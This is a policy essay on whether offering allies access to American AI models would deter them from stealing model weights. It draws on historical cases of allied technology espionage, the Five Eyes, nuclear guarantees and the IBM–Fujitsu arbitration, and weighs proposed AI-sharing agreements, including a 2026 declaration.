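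A government that expected a war within weeks could not wait for an open model. If it already had a source inside an American company, and its armed forces had planned around the model it had just lost, its position would be much like Israel's in 1968. Rusk's distinction between refusing a sale and breaking a commitment matters here because an ally that has never had a model won't have built its defences around it. Washington would therefore probably provoke less theft by declining to offer a new model than by cutting off one it had already promised.

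## Allies that spied on a partner that was already sharing

Israel, France and South Korea all had lawful access to American technology, and American officials suspected each of them of taking more. Their cases are the strongest evidence against the idea that access deters theft, because all three still had a good relationship with the United States to lose.

In February 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, gave a Senate committee a statement on spying by five allies. *Economic Espionage* (GAO, 1996) draws on American intelligence agencies and identifies the countries only by letter. Most of them wanted technology for their own arms industries. Stealing it gave them advanced weapons without the cost of research and made those weapons easier to export. Country A ran the most aggressive operation of any ally, and Country B had begun an "aggressive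 and massive" effort in the 1960s. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (Clarke, 1998) identifies Country A as Israel, citing press reports, and adds that the CIA publicly named Israel and France later in 1996 as "extensively engaged in espionage".

### Israel

In 1960, Israel's Defence Ministry began systematically collecting foreign science and technology through the office that became LAKAM, which later ran the spy Jonathan Pollard. France was then Israel's main arms supplier, so this work began when Israel had little American access to lose, and it continued after the United States became the main supplier. Clarke expects Israeli intelligence units to keep using their existing networks regardless of what Israel can now buy. He is a harsh critic of Israel, and some of his evidence comes from anonymous officials.

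By the 1980s Israel's access was unusually good. Its purchasing mission in New York, with a staff of about 200, spent American military aid on American weapons and kept liaison officers at many defence plants. A defence official told Clarke that some Israelis were caught in the early 1980s taking classified F-16 fighter blueprints out of the factory in Fort Worth, Texas. Israel was waiting for about 55 of the aircraft at the time. After the incident, the Israelis had to work from a separate facility outside the plant.

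The best-documented case began in October 1984, when Israel's purchasing mission hired Recon/Optical, a company near Chicago, to develop an aerial reconnaissance camera system for its air force. The American government paid for the whole project, as Judge Winter (1987) explains in *Recon/optical, Inc. v. Government of Israel*. JTA's *Federal Judge Rules in Favor of Israel in So-called Espionage Plot* reports a fixed price of $40 million and says the system would have clearly photographed a man smoking a cigarette 100 miles away.

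By mid-1985 Recon clearly could not meet the contract's specifications, and each side blamed the other. Recon made expensive changes that Israel denied ordering, and in May 1986 Recon terminated the contract. Israel then tried to recover up to $21.5 million it had already paid. During this dispute Recon's president publicly accused Israel of plotting to steal the company's technology. In Clarke's account, Recon's guards had caught three Israeli air force officers with 50,000 pages of technical documents. The contract allowed the officers to visit the company, and for at least a year they had used their visits to pass documents to El Op, an Israeli competitor.

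Israel denied the charges, calling them "a desperate attempt to influence a commercial contract dispute". An embassy spokesman described the affair as an ordinary argument between a supplier and a customer, according to JTA's *Israeli Official Denies Israel Tried to Gain Secret Technological Information*. At first the authorities gave Recon little support. Los Angeles Times' *No Criminality in Israeli Case, U.S. Aide Says* reported that the federal prosecutor in Chicago had found no crime after only a preliminary evaluation. The appeals court, which was ruling on the money rather than the documents, also saw no evidence of bad faith. Clarke writes that an arbitration panel eventually ordered Israel to pay Recon $3 million, less than 8% of the camera's price, for "perfidious" acts.

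If the officers began copying documents about a year before the guards caught them, they started around the time the project ran into trouble. Israel may have been protecting itself against a supplier that might never deliver. In that case, its lawful access was already failing, and the affair is weaker evidence about whether good access prevents theft. But El Op may simply have wanted to make such equipment. Clarke reports that the stolen optics apparently contributed critical elements of Ofek-3, an Israeli reconnaissance satellite, which suggests the documents were useful for much more than finishing one camera.

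Israel also reportedly tried to obtain items that Washington refused to sell. President Reagan banned exports of cluster bombs to Israel in 1982, after Israel broke an agreement not to use them against civilians. The Customs Service later intercepted Israeli agents suspected of seeking the technology to make them, though Israel denied trying to get around the ban. In 1985 a grand jury charged an American with smuggling 810 krytons to Israel. Krytons are electronic switches that can trigger nuclear weapons.

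None of this seems to have put Israel's access at risk. A former senior defence intelligence official told Clarke that Israel could "steal right and left, but we will still pump money in". The State Department persuaded the Justice Department not to prosecute anyone over the cluster bombs. Among the countries that American counterintelligence had accused of economic spying, Clarke found it hard to name one whose relations with Washington had truly suffered for it.

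In the worked example, an ally in Israel's position would steal because it could expect to lose almost nothing if caught. Israel's record is good evidence that sharing alone does not stop theft, but we can learn very little from it about an ally that expects to be cut off if caught.

### France

When Washington withheld American bombs and computers, France mostly built its own, but it also spied. Nolan's *French Espionage* traces the campaign to President de Gaulle, who authorised the foreign intelligence service to collect technology for French companies in the 1960s. American refusals to sell France large computers that decade may have encouraged the spying, but they can't explain why it continued long after France could buy most of what American computer companies sold.

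According to GAO, Country B's intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms in the late 1980s. The agents were apparently stealing unusually sensitive technical information for a struggling company at home. Country B is almost certainly France. Nolan writes that the French government has publicly acknowledged operations against IBM and Texas Instruments, among others, on behalf of Bull, which had absorbed the Plan Calcul's national computer company. France had first tried to build a computer industry, then spied to help what was left of it compete.

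Pierre Marion, who had run France's foreign intelligence service, defended the practice openly. He called espionage "an essential way for France to keep abreast of international commerce and technology" and said that France and the United States were allies in defence but economic competitors. On this view, the alliance did not cover trade, so closer military cooperation would have given France no reason to stop stealing from American companies.

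In 1993 a French list of intelligence targets, which the CIA had obtained, became public through testimony to Congress. Nolan reproduces the part about American aerospace, which names 15 companies or divisions in three orders of priority. Some of the targets are plainly commercial, such as Hughes's telecommunications satellites and General Dynamics' Atlas rockets, which the list describes as competing with the European rocket Ariane. But eight of the 15 entries include missile defence, strategic missiles or related military technology, much of which Washington would not have shared with France. The list is not evidence that France obtained any of the information it sought.

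Nolan also describes a French engineer who copied the source code of a small Palo Alto software company in July 1990, shortly before he was due to return home. The company sold risk-management software to banks but did not sell them the source code. The engineer had come to the United States under a French government scheme that paid him and required monthly reports on his employer's technology. He pleaded guilty to two felonies and got community service. The French consulate said its government had nothing to do with the theft. His participation in the scheme does not prove that the government was involved, because he may have hoped to sell the code himself.

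Nolan's account warrants some caution. His firm offered counterintelligence services to companies, so it stood to gain if they worried about spies. He also credits President Mitterrand with a reorganisation in 1968, 13 years before Mitterrand took office. But GAO and the CIA support his main claim, and Marion saw no need to deny it.

American companies made most of the public response. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Spy Game* reports that the CIA warned 49 defence firms that France was after their technology, and that some of them withdrew from the 1993 Paris air show. News broke in February 1995 that France had asked five Americans to leave for allegedly spying on its trade negotiators and its telecommunications policy. The Monitor suggested that French intelligence might have been taking revenge for the warning, while many Americans thought the French prime minister wanted to distract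 voters from his troubled presidential campaign. Both governments soon played the matter down.

### South Korea

South Korea bought its F-15K fighters with Tiger Eyes, a sensor suite that helps the crew navigate and aim at night or in bad weather. Lockheed Martin supplied the sensors but kept the knowledge of how to make them. It announced that the order would bring work to its plants in Orlando and Ocala, Florida (Lockheed Martin 2002).

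In June 2011 American officials examined a Tiger Eyes unit that South Korea had sent back for maintenance. They suspected that someone had broken its seal, taken it apart and reassembled it, according to a Korean press report republished by Asian Defence (2011). An American team went to South Korea in August to question the air force, which said the seals had broken during installation (Hankyoreh, *Suspicious of stolen technology, U.S. suspends weapon exports to S. Korea*). A week-long joint investigation in September found no proof. The Americans reportedly would not show their evidence because it might expose an informant, and the two governments seem to have reached different conclusions.

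Hankyoreh, a left-leaning newspaper, also reported that Washington had suspended exports of strategic weapons to South Korea, including the Global Hawk surveillance drone. Defense Industry Daily's *US-South Korea Rift?* noted that the report came from a single source, and that Congress could not have blocked a Global Hawk sale that nobody had formally announced. But the State Department did not deny the story when it had the chance. An American export official had earlier called the sale unlikely for a different reason, an international agreement on missile technology, according to FlightGlobal's *Missile technology restrictions limit exports of UAV*. By January 2013 the United States had formally offered South Korea four Global Hawks, according to AIN's *Korea Offered Four Global Hawks in $1.2 Billion Package* (2013), so any penalty lasted little more than a year.

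American officials reportedly also suspected that South Korea might have copied the technology in a radar jammer, a tank's fire controls and some torpedoes. They were shocked when South Korea tried to export the jammer to Pakistan, which might have put it on Chinese-made fighters. South Korea dropped the plan. Roll Call's *Does South Korea Steal U.S. Military Secrets?* (2013) quotes a later Foreign Policy report that described an "uncanny resemblance" between South Korean and American weapons. Resemblance is weak evidence of theft, because South Korean engineers had worked with American equipment for decades and their designs had to suit forces that fought alongside American ones.

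In April 2015 South Korea learned that Washington would not let Lockheed share four technologies for a planned South Korean fighter. Lockheed had offered 21 other technologies as part of South Korea's purchase of 40 F-35s, according to Defense News' *Tech Transfer Hobbles South Korea's Fighter Program* (2015). The four included a radar jammer, a targeting pod and an infrared search system, the kinds of equipment that American officials had suspected South Korea of copying or opening. South Korea had to develop the four itself. If its engineers did take Tiger Eyes apart, they apparently didn't learn enough to manage without American help.

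South Korea still depended on the supplier after buying the sensors. American officials later asked for six times the original price for spare parts because production had stopped, according to Global Business Press' *U.S. demands sharp rise in price of F-15Ks' sensor parts*. Such a customer has good reason to learn how the equipment works, even if it doesn't plan to copy or export it. An ally that built its systems around a hosted AI model would have a similar problem if the provider retired the model.

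### What the allies were after

| Ally | Lawful access | What it took, or allegedly took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Weapons, military aid and visits to the camera's maker | Technical documents from Recon/Optical | A $3 million award; no reported loss of access |
| France | Ordinary trade within a military alliance | Technical information from computer firms | Warnings to companies; some left an air show |
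| South Korea | F-15K fighters with the sensor installed | Possibly the sensor's design; never proved | An inquiry; perhaps a short suspension of some arms exports |

In each case the ally wanted something that its lawful access left out. The American government had banned the cluster bombs and could have lifted the ban. But IBM was very unlikely to sell its secrets to Bull, and Recon had no reason to share its expertise with El Op. The government could not have met those demands by being more generous to allies, unless it had forced companies to help their competitors.

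Commercial advantage explains much of what the spies sought, but this motive is hard to separate from the wish for independence. According to GAO, Country B considered it vital to make its own arms, but its forces bought too few to keep the factories going. It therefore had to export, and it needed technology as good as the Americans' to win customers. For such a government, buying American weapons is no substitute for stealing American technology, because every purchase takes an order away from its own industry.

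Access to AI models could have the same effect. When a French ministry subscribes to an American model, a French developer loses a customer. If the French government wanted a strong national AI industry, wide access to American models might make it more eager to help French developers catch up, legally or illegally.

Access to finished products also did not teach allies how to make them. Israel could fly the F-16 without knowing how to build it, and South Korea could aim with Tiger Eyes without being able to make one. None of the accounts describes an ally stealing finished copies of a weapon it could buy. Israel sailed away with its boats when France withheld them, and allegedly obtained smuggled krytons, but it paid for its F-16s. This is modest evidence that access replaces theft of the product itself, though fighters are much harder to steal than software.

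Good access might satisfy a cyber agency that wants to use a frontier model, just as it might satisfy an air force that wants to fly F-16s. A national AI developer is more like Bull or El Op. It would want training methods as well as weights, and hosted access provides neither. An ally's developers might therefore still be tempted to steal after its ministries and agencies had everything they needed.

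Joint development would teach an ally more, but the ally may still want the parts that the partnership leaves out. Indonesia is a partner in South Korea's new fighter, the KF-21. The military authorities believe that Indonesian technicians working at the manufacturer tried to leak data about the aircraft, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Confidential Information Leak Detected, Bid Restriction Review*, though the company claimed that only general materials were involved. In 2026, defence analysts expected Indonesia to receive an airframe but not core technologies such as the source code, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KF-21 draws interest from UAE, Poland and Philippines*.

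### The cases nobody sees

This record includes only exposed or suspected thefts, and access may affect which ones are discovered. Recon's guards could catch the Israeli officers because the contract had brought the officers into the building. An ally without such access might use a hacker or a distant middleman, whom nobody would notice. If so, allies with access are overrepresented in the known cases.

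The accusers also had interests at stake. Recon was in a dispute over money, and American aerospace companies were competing with French ones. South Korea was exporting more arms, and a military source quoted by Asian Defence said the United States was trying to limit those exports. A dispute gives a supplier a reason to exaggerate, but it can also give the supplier a reason to reveal a real theft that it would otherwise have kept quiet about to protect the relationship. An accusation's timing therefore doesn't show whether it is true.

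Peter Schweizer's book *Friendly Spies* accuses nearly every major American ally of sustained economic spying. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Spies Like These, Who Needs Enemies?* reviewed the book favourably but said its notes made it impossible to judge how reliable the more intriguing stories were.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has counted the allies that had access and did not steal. Suppose four of 20 allies with good access steal, and three of five allies without it do. The theft rate is then 20% with access and 60% without, yet most of the thieves had access. A historian who studied only the seven thieves could easily conclude that access does not reduce theft.

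A list from 1997 gives a rough idea of how many allies the famous cases leave out. Clarke cites an annual report in which American counterintelligence officials attributed 90% of economic intelligence collection against the United States to 12 countries. Only three of those countries, France, Germany and Italy, were NATO members. The United States had 12 other NATO allies at the time, and none were on the list. They included Britain and Canada, which had some of the closest access to American weapons and intelligence.

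This slightly supports the idea that access deters spying. A country could be absent because it was small or careful, or because American agencies were not looking for its spies. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said about 20 countries routinely spied on American economic plans and trade secrets, according to the Monitor. Britain and Canada also belonged to the Five Eyes, whose members trusted each other for reasons that went well beyond technology. One of GAO's five allies, Country E, had not targeted the United States as far as intelligence officials knew. The officials worried instead that American technology would leak through it to countries that the United States would not supply.

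A fair comparison would need a record of which technologies each ally requested, received, and tried to steal, including attempts that never became public. American counterintelligence files might contain much of this, but the comparison would be skewed unless investigators had watched allies with and without access equally closely. It would also have to account for how Washington decides which allies get access. Washington tends to share more with governments it already trusts, which could make access look more effective than it is. It may also offer access to governments that it fears will build or steal the technology anyway, which would make access look less effective than it is.

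Comparing technologies within a single ally would avoid some of these problems. South Korea's fighter programme allows an unusually clean test because Lockheed offered 21 technologies and Washington refused four. If access reduces theft, South Korean attempts at theft after April 2015 should have concentrated on those four, after allowing for each technology's usefulness and difficulty. The best evidence would come from the ally's own intelligence archives, like the East German database that Glitz and Meyersson used, but no American ally has opened comparable files.

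## Agreements that trade access for restraint

The United States could make restraint an explicit condition of access to AI models. Governments and companies have struck similar bargains over intelligence, nuclear protection and computer software, and several writers have proposed them for AI.

### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes countries share signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, more freely than most allies do. Their founding agreement, which American and British agencies signed in March 1946 and the two governments published in 2010, provides for an almost unrestricted exchange of intercepted messages and codebreaking methods. It covers only "foreign" communications, and its definition of a foreign country leaves out the United States, Britain and the British Commonwealth. The members' joint work therefore excludes their own communications, but the definition does not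 forbid one member from spying on another independently.

A 2005 draft directive from America's National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden leaked and the Guardian reported in 2013, describes a later understanding that neither the United States nor Britain would target the other's citizens. Each kept the right to do so when its national interest required. The draft proposed a procedure for such spying even where the partner government had refused permission, but it does not show that the agency adopted the procedure.

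There is at least one alleged exception in the other direction. Mike Frost, a former Canadian signals intelligence officer, wrote in a 1994 memoir that his agency had overheard the American ambassador discussing a wheat sale to China, and that Canada used the information to win the business. If he was right, a close intelligence partnership did not stop Canada from taking a commercial advantage that came up by chance.

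Still, the public record contains very few such cases for a partnership that has lasted 80 years. Each member receives far more from the others than it could plausibly steal from them, and would lose a great deal if they expelled it. But the members had fought a world war together and already trusted each other when they began to share. We can't tell how much of their restraint comes from the access rather than the trust that led to it.

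Access within the Five Eyes partnership has also depended on unrelated disputes. In 1985 the United States cut much of the intelligence it gave New Zealand because the country had turned away a warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand stayed in the partnership, and the relationship slowly recovered. Outsiders have also obtained allied secrets through the partnership. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold them to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012.

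### Germany's request for a no-spy agreement

After Snowden's leaks, Germany asked the United States for a formal promise not to spy on it. In August 2013, Chancellor Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, said Washington had offered to negotiate a "no-spy agreement". Reports that October that American intelligence had monitored Merkel's phone made the German government want the agreement much more. By January, however, the German press was reporting that the talks had nearly failed. President Obama said in 2014 that the United States had no such agreement with any country. American officials reportedly worried that other allies would ask for the same terms.

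Obama offered a narrower promise that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security reason. Washington would decide what counted as compelling, and Germany had no way to check. That July, German prosecutors were investigating an employee of the country's foreign intelligence service for selling documents to the CIA, and Berlin told the CIA's senior officer in Germany to leave.

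Germany might not have kept a mutual promise either. Der Spiegel reported in 2017 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had monitored American targets, including the White House, between 1998 and 2006.

These talks concerned political spying, which both governments wanted to remain free to do. A promise not to steal model weights would be much narrower, and the United States would give up little by making it mutual, since it says it does not steal technology to help its companies. Washington might still refuse to promise never to copy an ally's model for military reasons, and the ally could then reasonably ask why it should accept a stricter rule than its supplier.

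### Nuclear guarantees

A nuclear guarantee is a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary, so that the ally doesn't need its own. In a 2014 statistical study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, the political scientists Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that such guarantees significantly reduced the risk that countries would seek the bomb, although earlier studies had produced mixed results.

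The comparison is difficult because guarantees do not go to countries at random. A country that faces a dangerous neighbour is more likely to want a bomb and more likely to ask for protection, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. But a protector may prefer to offer guarantees to governments that have already decided against nuclear weapons, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

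Bleek and Lorber also examined South Korea, where the guarantee weakened while the threat stayed much the same. President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the following years. The United States then pressed him to give it up, and in early 1976 South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium. The timing suggests that doubts about the guarantee led Park to seek a bomb. It doesn't show that the guarantee alone persuaded him to stop, because Washington was also threatening him.

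Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 International Security article on West Germany centers on that threat. A guarantee reduces an ally's need for a bomb, but the ally may still want one in case its protector backs out. Gerzhoy argues that the United States overcame this by making protection conditional. American forces would stay if West Germany gave up nuclear weapons, but otherwise it risked losing them. He thinks this worked because West Germany could not defend itself alone against the Soviet Union.

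West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not cover making them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 it negotiated secretly with France and Italy to develop them jointly, until de Gaulle ended the project. By the 1960s West German pilots were training to drop American nuclear bombs, but American soldiers kept custody of the bombs, and the United States added coded locks. This was a little like having a connected instance of an AI model, because the weapons were on German soil but the supplier decided whether they would work. West Germany also gained a voice in NATO's nuclear planning. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, accepting international inspections.

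The guarantee provided both substitution and forfeiture, as the worked example uses those terms. Gerzhoy's argument implies that substitution alone was too weak, because West Germany kept looking for other options while under American protection. A cyber agency with good hosted access might also keep looking for a way to get the weights, unless it knew that stealing them would end its access.

American troops also made the promise to defend West Germany more believable. The United States had well over 200,000 of them there, and a Soviet invasion would have killed many, so Washington could not easily have stayed out of the war. It could still have brought the troops home, which is why the threat to withdraw them worked. A supplier that gives an ally hosted access to an AI model puts nothing comparable at risk.

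### IBM, Hitachi and Fujitsu

The computer industry offers a closer parallel to an ally that wants to learn from an American product. In the early 1980s, several Japanese companies sold mainframes that could run software written for IBM's. To build them, the companies needed to know how IBM's machines and programs worked, often before IBM had published the details.

Hitachi tried to buy this information secretly. After it had obtained some confidential IBM design manuals, it asked an American consultant for the rest. The consultant, a former IBM employee, told IBM, which went to the FBI. Undercover agents set up a fake consulting firm in California and sold Hitachi what it wanted for about $600,000. The FBI made arrests in June 1982. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year, and a court fined it $10,000. IBM got more from a civil settlement, in which Hitachi agreed to let IBM inspect its new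 products for five years.

Hitachi was already free to buy IBM's computers. Like Bull and Recon's Israeli competitor, it lacked knowledge its rival did not want to share.

IBM's dispute with another Japanese company, Fujitsu, ended in an arrangement to share some of that knowledge. IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions. The companies settled in 1983 but soon disagreed about what the settlement allowed. IBM had also begun to withhold source code that customers used to receive, which made the software harder to study lawfully. IBM took the dispute to arbitration in 1985.

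In September 1987 the two arbitrators, the law professor Robert Mnookin and the computer executive John Jones, ordered a system of supervised access in which selected Fujitsu engineers could study certain IBM materials inside a secured facility. The engineers recorded the information Fujitsu needed to make its software compatible, and an independent supervisor checked their notes before anything left the building. Other engineers, who had not seen IBM's code, then wrote Fujitsu's programs. In November 1988 the arbitrators ordered Fujitsu to pay IBM a total of about $833 million, largely for its past use of IBM's software, plus fees for future access.

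IBM could check what Fujitsu learned, and Fujitsu no longer had to guess whether its engineers were breaking the law. IBM could not simply close the facility after a quarrel, because the arbitrators had authority over both companies. The arbitrators could also treat compatibility information separately from the rest of the code, so it could be shared while the rest stayed protected.

An American developer could use a similar facility to let allied engineers study a model's weights and look for hidden behaviour, which hosted access does not allow. The engineers could leave with their findings but without a copy of the weights. This would help an ally's military decide whether to trust a model. It would help a national AI developer much less, because the developer would want the training methods, which are the product of expensive research and may have no part that is safe to share. An engineer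 who reads how a company trained its model to reason could remember the main idea without taking notes.

The IBM cases also involved companies under a shared legal system of contracts and courts. If an allied government broke the rules of a secured facility, an arbitrator would have little power to make its intelligence agency pay damages.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Proposals to share AI differ in how much they would strengthen the recipient relative to the United States. Sharing benefits means giving other countries valuable things, such as money, medical advances or monitored use of a good model, that don't much change the balance of power. Sharing power means giving them something that does, such as an unmonitored copy of the best American model or a vote on when American companies may release such a model. The line is blurry, since a large enough gift of money also brings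 power.

Dennis and colleagues divide what could be shared into three kinds: resources for developing AI, such as chips and expertise; access to finished systems; and financial proceeds. They regard access as relatively practical but caution that it needs rules against misuse. Sharing resources would do more for countries that want to develop their own AI, but it could spread dangerous capabilities. They add that deliberate sharing may be unnecessary where ordinary trade already spreads AI.

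Hosted access mostly shares a model's benefits. The supplier can, for example, offer an older or narrower model, limit its speed or monitor its use. These controls make it safer to offer a model widely, but they also make hosted access a poorer substitute for stolen weights. An intelligence agency that wants secrecy and independence is seeking power, so the United States may be unable to satisfy it with any amount of benefits.

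*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare article by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits, and stop countries outside the coalition from undermining these efforts. Control over advanced chips would help enforce the bargain, and the shared benefits would compensate members for accepting regulation. The title echoes President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards.

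As a deterrent to theft, the proposal mainly addresses the first premise, because members would receive some of what they might otherwise steal. Members would also have more to lose if the coalition could exclude them for stealing. Regulators could inspect large data centres and developers, but they might not find a small intelligence facility running a stolen model. The United States would be the hardest member to punish, because its companies build the leading models.

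This imbalance could grow. If AI gave the United States an overwhelming military and economic lead, Washington could break its promises with almost no consequences for itself. Other countries might foresee this and refuse to give up their own programmes, even for an offer that would benefit everyone if Washington kept it. Washington would make its promise more credible by handing over some control before it had such a lead, but it is likely to resist doing so most strongly when it expects to gain that lead.

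### Whether better security encourages a race

Some people who want AI benefits shared worry that if American companies protect their weights very well and share nothing, a country that loses the race to build the best AI could neither steal the winner's model nor use it lawfully. That would make losing worse and give the country more reason to build its own, perhaps with less care for safety. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest that sharing could calm competition by making "losing" seem less bad.

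Suppose that building the leading model is worth 100 to a country, and that a national programme costs 12 and raises its chance of leading by 20 percentage points. If the country could expect to get 60 by stealing from the leader, the programme would add 20% of the remaining 40, or 8, which is less than it costs. If better security cut the expected value of theft to 20, the programme would add 16 and be worthwhile. If the country were then offered hosted access worth 50, the programme would add only 10, and the country would again prefer not to race.

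There is some historical evidence that theft can replace development. East Germany's own research, for example, tended to shrink as it stole more. But a government with good developers might use stolen weights to speed up its own programme rather than to avoid having one.

The main reply is that security weak enough to let a French agency copy a model may also let in Chinese intelligence or a criminal group. A thief could remove the safeguards from a model that is good at hacking or designing biological weapons. The extra danger might easily outweigh any calming effect on the race, especially because an ally's national programme may never get close to the frontier.

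In this example, hosted access reduces the pressure to race without letting anyone copy the weights. The argument about racing is therefore a fairly good reason to share access but a poor reason to leave weights unprotected. It applies less to governments that want independence for its own sake, since hosted access might be worth only 10 or 20 to them. Open-weight models also limit how badly a country can lose.

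### Making access harder to withdraw

Leicht starts from allies' weak bargaining power as customers. Serving each additional user takes scarce chips, so a developer that serves an allied government may have less capacity for an American company. He also expects any administration that controls access to eventually use that control in unrelated disputes, as the Trump administration has done with other kinds of American leverage.

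Under his proposal to trade cheap energy for guaranteed access, the ally could cut power to a company's local data centres if the company broke its promise. The data centres would play a role similar to that of American troops in West Germany, because abandoning the ally would put them at risk. But the company would bear the loss even though Washington may be the one that orders it to end access. Companies might lobby against such an order, but Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to oppose the June 2026 order and still obeyed it the same day.

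A guarantee could still deter an ally that badly wants the weights. In the worked example, if such an ally thinks its access is 70% likely to last, it gains about 5 points on average by attempting theft. If the guarantee raises that estimate to 90%, the ally loses about 3 points on average by trying.

The data centres could also make theft easier. Leicht himself warns that weights in an unsecured data centre would be vulnerable, and that many countries have not begun to think about securing theirs. The company could reduce this risk by using the foreign site for less sensitive models and serving the frontier model from the United States. The ally would then lose access to the frontier model if someone cut the cables, but the company would still risk its investment if it broke its promise.

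Chicago Policy Review proposes rules for governments rather than a contract with companies. It expects Washington to give different allies different versions of American models, with close allies such as Japan and Britain bargaining for stronger models and shorter delays. It therefore argues that the United States should tell allies what determines their level of access, when it may restrict that access, and what protects them from a sudden cut-off. Under its proposal, the United States should revoke access only in emergencies, and the rules should treat hosted models separately from transfers of weights.

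In return for better access, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit their transfer to others. These duties bear mostly on the fourth premise, because they would make it harder for a third party to steal a model through an ally. Incident reports could also help investigators notice a theft, though a government would not report a theft it had ordered.

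The proposal does less to stop Washington from breaking its own rules. Its main argument is that each arbitrary cut-off would push allies to look for alternatives, which would reduce American influence. That loss is real but would come slowly, and a president facing an urgent security warning might accept it. A treaty or an act of Congress would bind the government more firmly than a published framework, if either could pass.

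### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at a meeting of the American-led Pax Silica group, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which deals directly with the theft of AI technology. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Seven countries had signed the group's original declaration in December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian government. India, Qatar and the UAE were not among them. France, Germany and Canada signed neither text.

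The new declaration defines two kinds of asset that the signatories will work together to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give someone a military or intelligence advantage or threaten economic security. A frontier model's weights seem to fit this definition. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules against undue access to these assets.

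This wording is mainly about outsiders. The declaration refers to acquisition by hostile actors and calls the signatories "aligned partners", although the goal Combs reports, combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, could apply to a partner too. American officials have suspected two of the signatories, Israel and South Korea, of taking American technology. An Israeli agency that copied an American model would clearly violate the spirit of the declaration, but the reported text includes no explicit promise by the signatories not to steal from one another and no penalty for doing so.

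It also does not guarantee access to any model. According to the Times of Oman, it comes closest when it stresses mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies and says that diversified supply chains help countries keep access to critical ones. A Japanese official could quote these lines in a dispute, but they would not have obliged Washington to exempt Japan from the June order.

The declaration lacks the legal force of a treaty, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Singapore's digital ministry likewise called the original Pax Silica text non-binding (MDDI, 2025). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the new text leaves its implementation open. The text proposes five working groups, including one on the adoption of advanced AI and another on security. The adoption group could work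 out which models each partner may use and the security group could set the conditions, which would turn the general language into a bargain.

Some of the companies that control access had signed another declaration in Paris six days earlier. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories, along with the leaders of Britain, Canada, France, Japan and five other countries. The United States government did not sign. The text calls for advanced AI that is "widely available to all", but its commitments cover evaluation, accountability and reporting, not government access to models. Its plans for sharing information about serious cyber incidents might help a developer learn of a theft sooner.

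### Who would judge a breach

The table compares the arrangements by the premise each supports most, how anyone would check the recipient's compliance, and what would stop the supplier from breaking its commitments.

| Arrangement | What it helps most | Check on the recipient | Restraint on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Raises the cost of exposure | No known inspections; close daily cooperation | It needs the others' intelligence |
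| Guarantee to West Germany | Replaces a bomb; raises the cost of building one | International inspections | Troops stationed in the country |
| IBM and Fujitsu | Replaces secret copying | A supervised facility | Binding arbitration |
| *Chips for Peace* | Replaces some of what theft would bring | Regulation of developers and chips | Weak if one country leads by far |
| Data centres for access | Makes access more reliable | Depends on the contract | Money invested abroad |
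| Allied-access framework | Makes access more reliable; protects against third parties | Common standards and incident reports | Published rules; loss of influence |
| San Francisco Declaration | May make theft by outsiders harder | Left to later decisions | No binding promise |

None of the AI arrangements specifies what would happen to an ally that stole a model. This matters most if the ally's access is otherwise guaranteed. In the worked example, if an ally badly wants the weights and would keep its access even if caught, theft is worthwhile unless the ally faces other losses of more than 80 points. If stealing ended the guarantee, other losses of just over 25 points would be enough to make theft not worthwhile.

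Somebody has to decide whether the ally has broken the agreement. If Washington alone decides, it can end the ally's guaranteed access by making an accusation, so the ally still depends on American goodwill. If the ally has to agree, a guilty government can keep its access by refusing. A panel that both sides chose in advance, like the arbitrators in the Fujitsu case, could avoid both problems.

The panel would need evidence, and Washington might not want to reveal its sources, as in the dispute over the Tiger Eyes sensor. Washington could show the evidence privately to a few cleared panel members, but it might still prefer to drop the case. The developer's own evidence, such as hidden marks that identify each licensed copy of the weights, would be easier to share. An agreement could require those marks, along with inspections, before the ally received the model.
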